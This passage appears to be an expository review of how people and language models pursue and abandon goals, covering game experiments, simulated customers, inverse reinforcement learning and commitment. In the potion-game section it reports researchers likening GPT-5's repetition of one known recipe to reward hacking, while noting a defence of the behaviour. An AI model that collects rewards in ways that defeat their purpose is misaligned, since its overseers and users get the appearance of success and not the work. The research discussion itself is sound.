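Poor play can look like persistence. A player with no attachment to her crab might overlook the fish offer half the time. When she does, she stays with crab, even when fish would save her several rounds. These trials raise her fitted indifference point above zero, as if she were reluctant to leave. An assistant that relied on the average would treat her like someone who had noticed the fish and preferred to finish her crab.

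An average can also hide differences between individuals. If half of a group has an indifference point of 0 and the other half has 6, the average is 3, though nobody in the group has an indifference point of 3. People in the fishing game varied about three times as much as Gemini's runs. The difference between the two distributions was not statistically reliable, but Gemini runs may be a poor substitute for a group of people, especially for finding out who is unusually stubborn.

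### Choosing which potion to make

The main experiment gave players more goals to choose from. In an alchemy game, 175 people chose which of six potions to make and then tried to find its recipe, an ordered sequence of two or four ingredients. Some potions had other potions as ingredients, so knowing one recipe could help with another. After a short practice, players could pursue any potion in each of 144 rounds. They then took a surprise test on all the recipes. They earned nothing for learning the recipes. Each of the five models played a text version 50 times.

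| Player | Correct while choosing freely | Correct in the surprise test | Chose the same potion again |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% |

People typically worked out one recipe after another and then practised them in rotation. GPT-5 usually found one recipe and made that potion for the rest of the game, which explains its high score during free choice and its low score in the test. Molinaro and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, which means collecting rewards in a way that defeats their purpose. However, the instructions never told the models to learn every recipe, so repeating a known potion was a reasonable way to succeed. This defence applies less well to Claude, which favoured the first potion on the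 list in every game and seldom found the recipe.

People also searched systematically, trying the first and second ingredients, then the first and third, and so on, which amounts to carrying out a plan over several rounds. They averaged about 13 such steps, while no model averaged more than 4. Each prompt listed all of a model's earlier attempts, which may have reduced its need for a system, but shortening that list did not make the models more systematic.

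The game offers only weak evidence about nested goals. The surprise test included two new potions whose recipes players could infer from those they knew. People got these recipes right 15% of the time, and the models between 4% and 10%, so neither made much use of the links between recipes.

Molinaro and colleagues then tried to make the models behave more like people by telling some of them to act as a university student taking part for course credit. GPT-5 and Qwen3 repeated goals as often as before, while Gemini's rate fell from 53% to 33%, further from the human figure. Asking for up to 100 words of step-by-step reasoning before each choice had a somewhat larger effect. Qwen3 repeated goals 69% of the time instead of 94%, and its test score doubled to 38%. But GPT-5 repeated goals even more often (98%), and Gemini's rate fell to 30%, again further from the human figure.

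To check whether the text format was responsible, they had GPT-5.4 play a web version of the game like the one people had played. It chose the same potion again 84% of the time, often with the same wrong ingredients, and scored 18% in the surprise test. It differed from people on every measure except which screen position it preferred. The format therefore doesn't explain the gap by itself, although trouble operating the website could have contributed to this result.

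### Predicting a person and choosing for oneself

These results are weaker evidence about current models than they appear in the tables. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in the main tests. A single setting could also change the results. Centaur chose the same potion again 35% of the time at the usual level of randomness, but 99% of the time with randomness switched off. The fishing-net data had been public since the original study, so Gemini may have seen them in training, and its close match to people could be partly memory.

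A more basic limit is that the models were mostly choosing for themselves, whereas an assistant helping the traveller has to work out what she is trying to do. A friend who would switch to Seville at once may still know that she won't. Similarly, Claude's refusal to leave a net does not show that it would fail to predict when a particular player will leave hers. Even with the student persona, the models were asked to behave like a typical participant and were given no record of anyone's choices.

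Centaur predicts people's individual choices well, but behaves differently from them when it plays a game itself. A direct test would give a model the first half of a real player's fishing record and ask it to predict on which later trials she will abandon her net. Scoring only the trials where a switch was tempting would prevent the model from doing well by predicting that she never switches.

### Language models as simulated customers

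Language models are commonly used to simulate customers, which requires them to pursue goals as a person would. Developers test and train customer-service assistants on these simulated customers because conversations with real ones are expensive. Each simulated customer receives a written goal, such as returning one item and exchanging another.

Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, found that such simulators failed to act as their goals required between 10% and 40% of the time. The models were older and mostly smaller than those in the potion game. In about 50 conversations the researchers examined by hand, a third of the failures came from forgetting or confusing parts of the goal, as when a simulator returned both items. Another 11% came from giving one part too much weight, for instance by continuing to pursue something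 impossible and neglecting the rest.

Their remedy was an explicit record of sub-goals. A language model splits the goal into parts and, after every exchange, marks each task as complete, incomplete, or attempted but blocked. Showing this list to the simulator before each reply raised its success rate by up to 5.4 percentage points. Further training, first on conversations that reasoned about the list and then by reinforcement learning, brought the gain to as much as 14.1 points, and the simulator no longer needed to see the list. This is evidence against leaving structure out altogether, because the general learner did better with sub-goals written down and could track them unaided only after training on examples that contained them. *UserLM-R1* (2026) takes a related approach, in which the simulator reasons about its decisions and changes of state before it replies.

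These nested goals are complete from the start and do not change. In one of Mehri and colleagues' examples, a simulated customer who should insist on a refund accepts store credit, which counts as a failure. A real customer might accept the credit because she is tired of arguing or has seen something else she wants. If every change of mind counts as an error, a simulator trained to avoid errors will never simulate a customer who reconsiders, and an assistant trained with it will not learn to recognise when a customer has changed her mind.

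## Telling commitment apart from other causes of persistence

A customer may keep asking for a refund because she has committed to getting one, or because a refund is still her best option. Her requests look the same either way. In the restaurant and collection games, people kept to their goals for longer than a plain reward-maximiser would, but several causes could likewise produce that. A model of human goals needs intentions only if it predicts worse without them, so it is worth working out what models predict with and without them.

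### Three agents

Imagine three simulated players in the restaurant game. Each step costs 1 unit and the two restaurants are equally good.

- The reward maximiser heads for whichever restaurant is nearer now and keeps no record of where it was going.
- The switching-cost agent also maximises reward, but it remembers its current goal and pays k units to change it. It changes only if the other restaurant is more than k steps nearer.
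- The committed agent keeps its goal without comparing the restaurants until something triggers reconsideration, such as a blocked path. It then compares them afresh and heads for the nearer one.

The predictions below are calculations from these definitions, not results from a published experiment.

In the drift test, a player ends up two steps farther from the restaurant they first chose than from the other one. The reward maximiser goes to the nearer one. Cheng and colleagues gave their version a reward of 30 for arriving, a penalty of 1/30 per step, a discount factor of 0.9 and β = 2.5. If we ignore further drifts, these settings make a step towards the nearer restaurant over 10,000 times as likely as a step towards the farther one. The model's score of 0 out of 50 was therefore almost certain in advance.

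The switching-cost agent goes back to its first choice if k is more than 2. With softmax noise, it does so with probability

P(return) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (k − 2))).

People returned 70% of the time, which fits k = 2.85 if β is 1 and k = 2.28 if β is 3. That rate also fits a group in which 70% of people would never switch to save two steps and 30% always would.

The committed agent's behaviour depends on what makes it reconsider. If only a blocked path does, it always returns. If any surprise does, as in SIPS, the drift makes it compare the restaurants, and it always switches. So an agent with an intention can behave like the reward maximiser here, and an agent with only a switching cost can behave like most people.

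### Crossroads and leftover dots

At the crossroads, the closed path leads only to restaurant A, while the open path leads to both restaurants. The closed path is no shorter for a player who wants A, so none of the three agents, as defined so far, has a reason to prefer it.

The switching-cost agent does prefer the closed path if it allows for its own lapses. Suppose the open path has four steps, and at each one the agent has a 10% chance of wandering off towards B. The chance of at least one lapse is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If a lapse lowers utility by 3 units, the open path is about 1 unit worse on average, and with β = 1 the agent takes the closed path 74% of the time. The committed agent also favours the closed path if it expects the open path to make it reconsider and wants to avoid that effort. Self-binding is therefore evidence against a switching cost alone, but not against a switching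 cost combined with some foresight about lapses.

Reward maximisation can also explain why people who reached the crossroads right away tended to take the open path, if they were unsure of their own tastes. Suppose a player expects to learn a few steps later that one restaurant is worth 1 unit more to her than the other, and each is equally likely to be the better one. The open path always lets her go to the better restaurant, while the closed path leads there half the time. The open path is therefore worth half a unit more on average, so with β = 1 she takes the closed path only 38% of the time.

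The choice of comparison model also matters here. Some models used in inverse reinforcement learning give each whole route a probability that rises with its total reward. If the open path has one shortest route to each restaurant and the closed path has one to A, such a model takes the closed path about a third of the time, no matter how late the crossroads comes. People's preference, however, reverses after a few steps.

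In the dot game, the reward maximiser has no preference between an old dot and a new one at the same distance. The switching-cost agent prefers the old dot only if it chose that dot as its next goal before finishing with the current one. If it chooses its next goal only after reaching the current one, it has no earlier choice to switch from. The committed agent prefers the old dot only if it also plans ahead and the appearance of a new dot doesn't trigger it to reconsider.

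| Agent | Drift makes first choice two steps farther | Crossroads, with a goal already chosen | Old and new dots equally far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | Switches | No preference | No preference |
| Switching-cost agent | Returns if k is above 2 | Closed path, if it allows for its own lapses | Old dot, if it chose its next goal early |
| Committed agent | Returns, unless the drift is a trigger | Closed path, if it wants to avoid reconsidering | Old dot, if it planned ahead and a new dot is not a trigger |

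The curve fitted to the dot game implies a switching cost of about 0.84 steps. If players in the drift test had the same cost and noise, they would have gone back 34% of the time, about half the observed rate. A single fixed cost therefore does not seem to explain both games, though this is only suggestive because the games had different players and rules. Either a cost that grows once someone sets off or a commitment that strengthens with action would fit better.

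### Looking only a few steps ahead

A person may also persist because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see why she should stop. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, built a model in which foresight varies with the situation. It learns one reward function and several policies. Each policy sums reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate of all later reward. A router network weights the policies according to the current situation.

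The model was tested on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. In episodes held back from training, its top prediction matched the person's action 64.7% of the time for the road crossing and 71.8% for the highway, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight.

The fishing-net game shows how short foresight can look like commitment. Suppose a player has 24 units of crab in a net that holds 40, and each trial offers 2 units of crab or 8 of fish. After three more trials, she would have 30 units if she stayed with crab or 24 if she switched to fish, so a player who looks three trials ahead stays with crab. A player who looks five trials ahead sees that fish would fill the net, and switches. If people look less far ahead as the net fills, they will also become more persistent with progress, which is what the real players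 did. Holton and colleagues found that a one-trial horizon predicted choices worse than their tree search, but they did not test a horizon that changes.

Short foresight explains the drift test less well. A player who can't see as far as either restaurant should be indifferent between them, so she should return to her first choice about half the time, rather than the observed 70%. Her estimate of what lies beyond her horizon could favour the restaurant she first chose, but that estimate would then serve as a memory of her goal.

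Kim and colleagues inferred how far ahead people looked from their actions, assuming that each policy optimizes the same reward. Their measures of foresight correlated with self-reported anxiety and motor impulsivity, which is some evidence that they capture a real trait. But the router has no memory of earlier choices, so the model cannot represent a decision that someone has already made.

### Why the same behaviour fits many explanations

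Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot separate what a person wants from how she pursues it. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns her rewards into actions and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and has to infer both R and p.

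For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. When the traveller flies to Lisbon although Seville has become the better bargain, all of these explanations fit:

- She prefers Lisbon and does what she prefers.
- She prefers Seville, but by less than it would cost her to change goals.
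- She prefers Seville and is keeping to a decision she made in March.
- She wants to avoid Lisbon and always does the opposite of what she wants.
- She wants nothing in particular and flies to Lisbon regardless.

A preference for simple explanations doesn't exclude the last two, even though they look absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward function. A program that describes the true pair can also compute the person's behaviour by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines turn that behaviour into an empty explanation, such as a planner that ignores rewards, so the empty explanation is never much longer than the true one. Reversing both the planner and the rewards also adds very little length, so the observer can't even use simplicity to determine whether the person loves or hates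 what she pursues.

This argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a formal proof, that the true explanation is much longer than the empty ones because it must specify the size of every human bias in every situation. If they are right, a search for the simplest explanation would favour an empty one.

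An assistant that acts on the wrong explanation can do great harm. Its regret is the gap between the reward it achieves for someone and the best it could have achieved. Whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits all the evidence.

Skalse and Abate, whose papers Kim and colleagues cite for the same ambiguity, have studied misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning, where the observer assumes the wrong planner. In the drift test, for example, suppose a player likes both restaurants equally but has a switching cost of 3. After the drift, she walks two extra steps to the left-hand restaurant. An observer who assumes that she maximises reward concludes that the left-hand restaurant is worth at least 2 units more to her. On a new map, an assistant with this belief would take her there even if it were one step farther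 than the other, so she would walk an extra step for no benefit. Watching her return to the left after similar drifts would only make the observer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

### Assumptions and varied settings

Armstrong and Mindermann do not consider the task hopeless, but they think an observer needs what they call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. People often agree about each other's motives, so they must share some of these assumptions. The observer can also use data to adjust an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call one such method promising. It starts with a model of a noisily rational planner, then changes the model to fit someone who is systematically irrational.

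An observer who assumes that every traveller resembles one of the three agents has already ruled out a traveller who wants the opposite of what she does. Further experiments can then help the observer work out which of the three a given traveller resembles.

An observer can recover a perfectly rational person's reward function, apart from details such as its scale, by watching them in enough environments. This does not work when the planner is unknown, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Observing more settings then helps only if the observer also assumes that something stays the same from one setting to the next.

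The driver in the forum exchange about hierarchical planning wants to win a racing game but drives badly and loses. One participant asked how varied the data would have to be for a model to learn that she has an idea of how well she is doing, that she wanted to do well, and that she lost because she controlled the car poorly. The participant thought racing data might be enough, without asking her anything. If she drives badly whatever she is trying to do, the simplest account combines her bad driving with a goal that explains the rest of her behavior.

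Suppose she clips three corners in ten in races, practice laps and leisurely drives alike. Her choice of road is then better evidence of what she wants than the clipped corners, which reveal little. At each fork, a driver who wants to win heads for the faster but harder road 80% of the time, and one who is out for a pleasant drive does so 50% of the time. If she heads for the faster road at five forks in a row, the odds that she wants to win rise by a factor of 1.6⁵, or about 10, even if she hits the barrier every time and finishes last.

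So a model could learn that she wanted to win, as long as it represents her choice of roads separately from her control of the car and assumes that her skill does not depend on her goal. If she drove badly only in races, nerves and a lack of interest in winning would both fit the clipped corners. The same approach could help identify commitment. Someone who is slow to change course in every task, including those where she never chose a goal, is probably reluctant to switch in general.

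### Planned disruptions

Two kinds of disruption would distinguish a fixed switching cost from a commitment. In the first, a shortcut to the other restaurant opens in plain view, but the player's own route stays clear. In the second, a gate on her route closes briefly and reopens, which gives her a reason to reconsider even though her route ends up unchanged. Suppose the switching-cost agent has k = 3, and the committed agent reconsiders only when an obstacle blocks its route.

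| What happens | Switching-cost agent | Committed agent |
|---|---|---|
| The other restaurant becomes 4 steps nearer, with no obstacle | Switches | Stays |
| The other restaurant is 2 steps nearer and a gate briefly closes | Stays | Switches |

If people's choices followed the right-hand column, a fixed switching cost could not explain them. A modeller could instead assume that the cost disappears after an interruption, but the model would then need a variable for whether the person is reconsidering, which is close to what a theory of intention proposes.

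The first row is weaker evidence than the second because a player who stays may not have noticed the shortcut. The experimenters could ask her afterwards whether she saw it. They would also need to introduce the disruptions at the same stage of the journey, because momentum could make people more persistent later. Varying the size of the detour would give each person's threshold.

Another useful disruption is to replace the player partway through. A newcomer who takes over a half-full net has the same progress and faces the same offers as the person who filled it. If the newcomer is just as reluctant to leave, as short foresight would predict, the original player's decision is not needed to explain her persistence. If they differ, the player's history matters, but this comparison does not show whether it works through commitment, a switching cost or habit.

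### Asking people about their plans

Experimenters could also pause the game and ask players whether they have decided on a restaurant. If players who say they have decided persist more than undecided players in the same position, a model based only on position and reward is missing a factor that predicts persistence. Players who have decided may also like their restaurant more, so the experimenters should ask separately how much players like each restaurant.

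Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to be careful with such answers. People's reports of their own values can depend on the order of the questions, and people are partly blind to their own biases. In one study they cite, participants disagreed about which choice was rational in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. "Have you decided?" is easier to answer than "Was that rational?", but asking it may still turn a vague leaning into a decision, and the earlier experiments suggest that being watched makes players more persistent. Asking a random half of the players would show how much the question itself changes their behaviour.

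Stated plans are most useful for steps that someone has not yet taken. A player might say that she will collect the red key and then the blue one, but has not planned beyond that. If a model has inferred from her moves so far that she has planned those two steps and nothing further, it has recovered her partial plan. Predicting her next move correctly is weaker evidence, because many plans begin with the same move.

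### Measuring intention from outcomes

A different approach scores how strongly behaviour is directed at an outcome. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), proposes two measures for agents that act in an MDP, agency and the intention quotient. They can be used to analyse afterwards whether an agent intended an outcome, which could help settle responsibility when an autonomous system causes harm.

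One simple way to build a score of this general kind compares the agent's behaviour with the extremes available to it:

score = (p − p_min) / (p_max − p_min),

where p is the probability of the outcome under the agent's policy, and p_min and p_max are the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy could have produced. If a car could have kept the chance of a collision at 0.1 or raised it to 0.5, and its policy gave 0.2, the score is 0.25. A small difference between the extremes means that the agent had little influence, so its score says little about what it was aiming at.

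Such a score can help to exclude accidents, but not to identify the cause of persistence. After the drift, a player could either reach the left-hand restaurant for certain or avoid it altogether. Anyone who reliably walks to it scores 1, whether she likes it more, would lose something by switching, or is keeping to a decision. An investigator may be able to examine a program's policy directly, but has to estimate a person's policy from a limited record of what she did.

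### When a means stops serving its end

None of these tests shows whether a model represents what a sub-goal is for. An experimenter can test this by changing the setting so that the sub-goal no longer helps. Suppose a player is on her way to fetch a key for the door that guards a gem, and the door opens by itself. Fetching the key would now add two steps. If she wanted it only for the door, she should go straight to the gem. An agent with a penalty of 3 units for dropping any current goal, including a sub-goal, would still fetch the key, because the penalty outweighs the two extra steps. The designer could penalize the agent only for changing its final goal, but the model would then have to represent which goals are means to others.

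de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that links between means and ends also let a model infer some values from others. People care about many things that their behaviour never reveals. Hardly anyone has had the chance to show that they don't want a scorpion in the bedroom, yet an observer can infer it from their wish to stay healthy. In the same way, if Miriam does not want flu and believes that a vaccine prevents it, she probably wants the vaccine. If she gets vaccinated, she probably wants to avoid flu.

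In de Font-Reaulx's proposal, the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Miriam values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. The vaccine improves her expected value from −20 to −5, a gain of 15. If the injection itself is worth −3 to her, being vaccinated is worth 12. If she learns she is already immune, the gain disappears and being vaccinated is worth −3, so she should cancel her appointment.

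An inverse reinforcement learning program that had learned only that being vaccinated is worth 12 units to her would predict that she would go anyway. It also could not infer that she would welcome some other protection against flu. A utility function can represent that she values both the vaccine and her health, but not that she values the vaccine because it protects her health.

De Font-Reaulx's argument offers a formula but no tested system, and it needs assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Miriam might be getting vaccinated to protect a grandparent or because her employer insists, so the observer still needs to judge which ends are likely. The argument also leaves open what an assistant should do when someone values a means because of a false belief, as when a smoker thinks smoking is almost harmless.

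Commitment complicates the inference further, because a person may keep to a means after it has stopped serving the end she chose it for. If the traveller's only reason for going to Lisbon was to see a friend, and she still goes after the friend has moved away, an observer who assumes that every means serves a current end will have to invent a new one. The observer might decide that she loves the city's museums and plan her next holiday around them.
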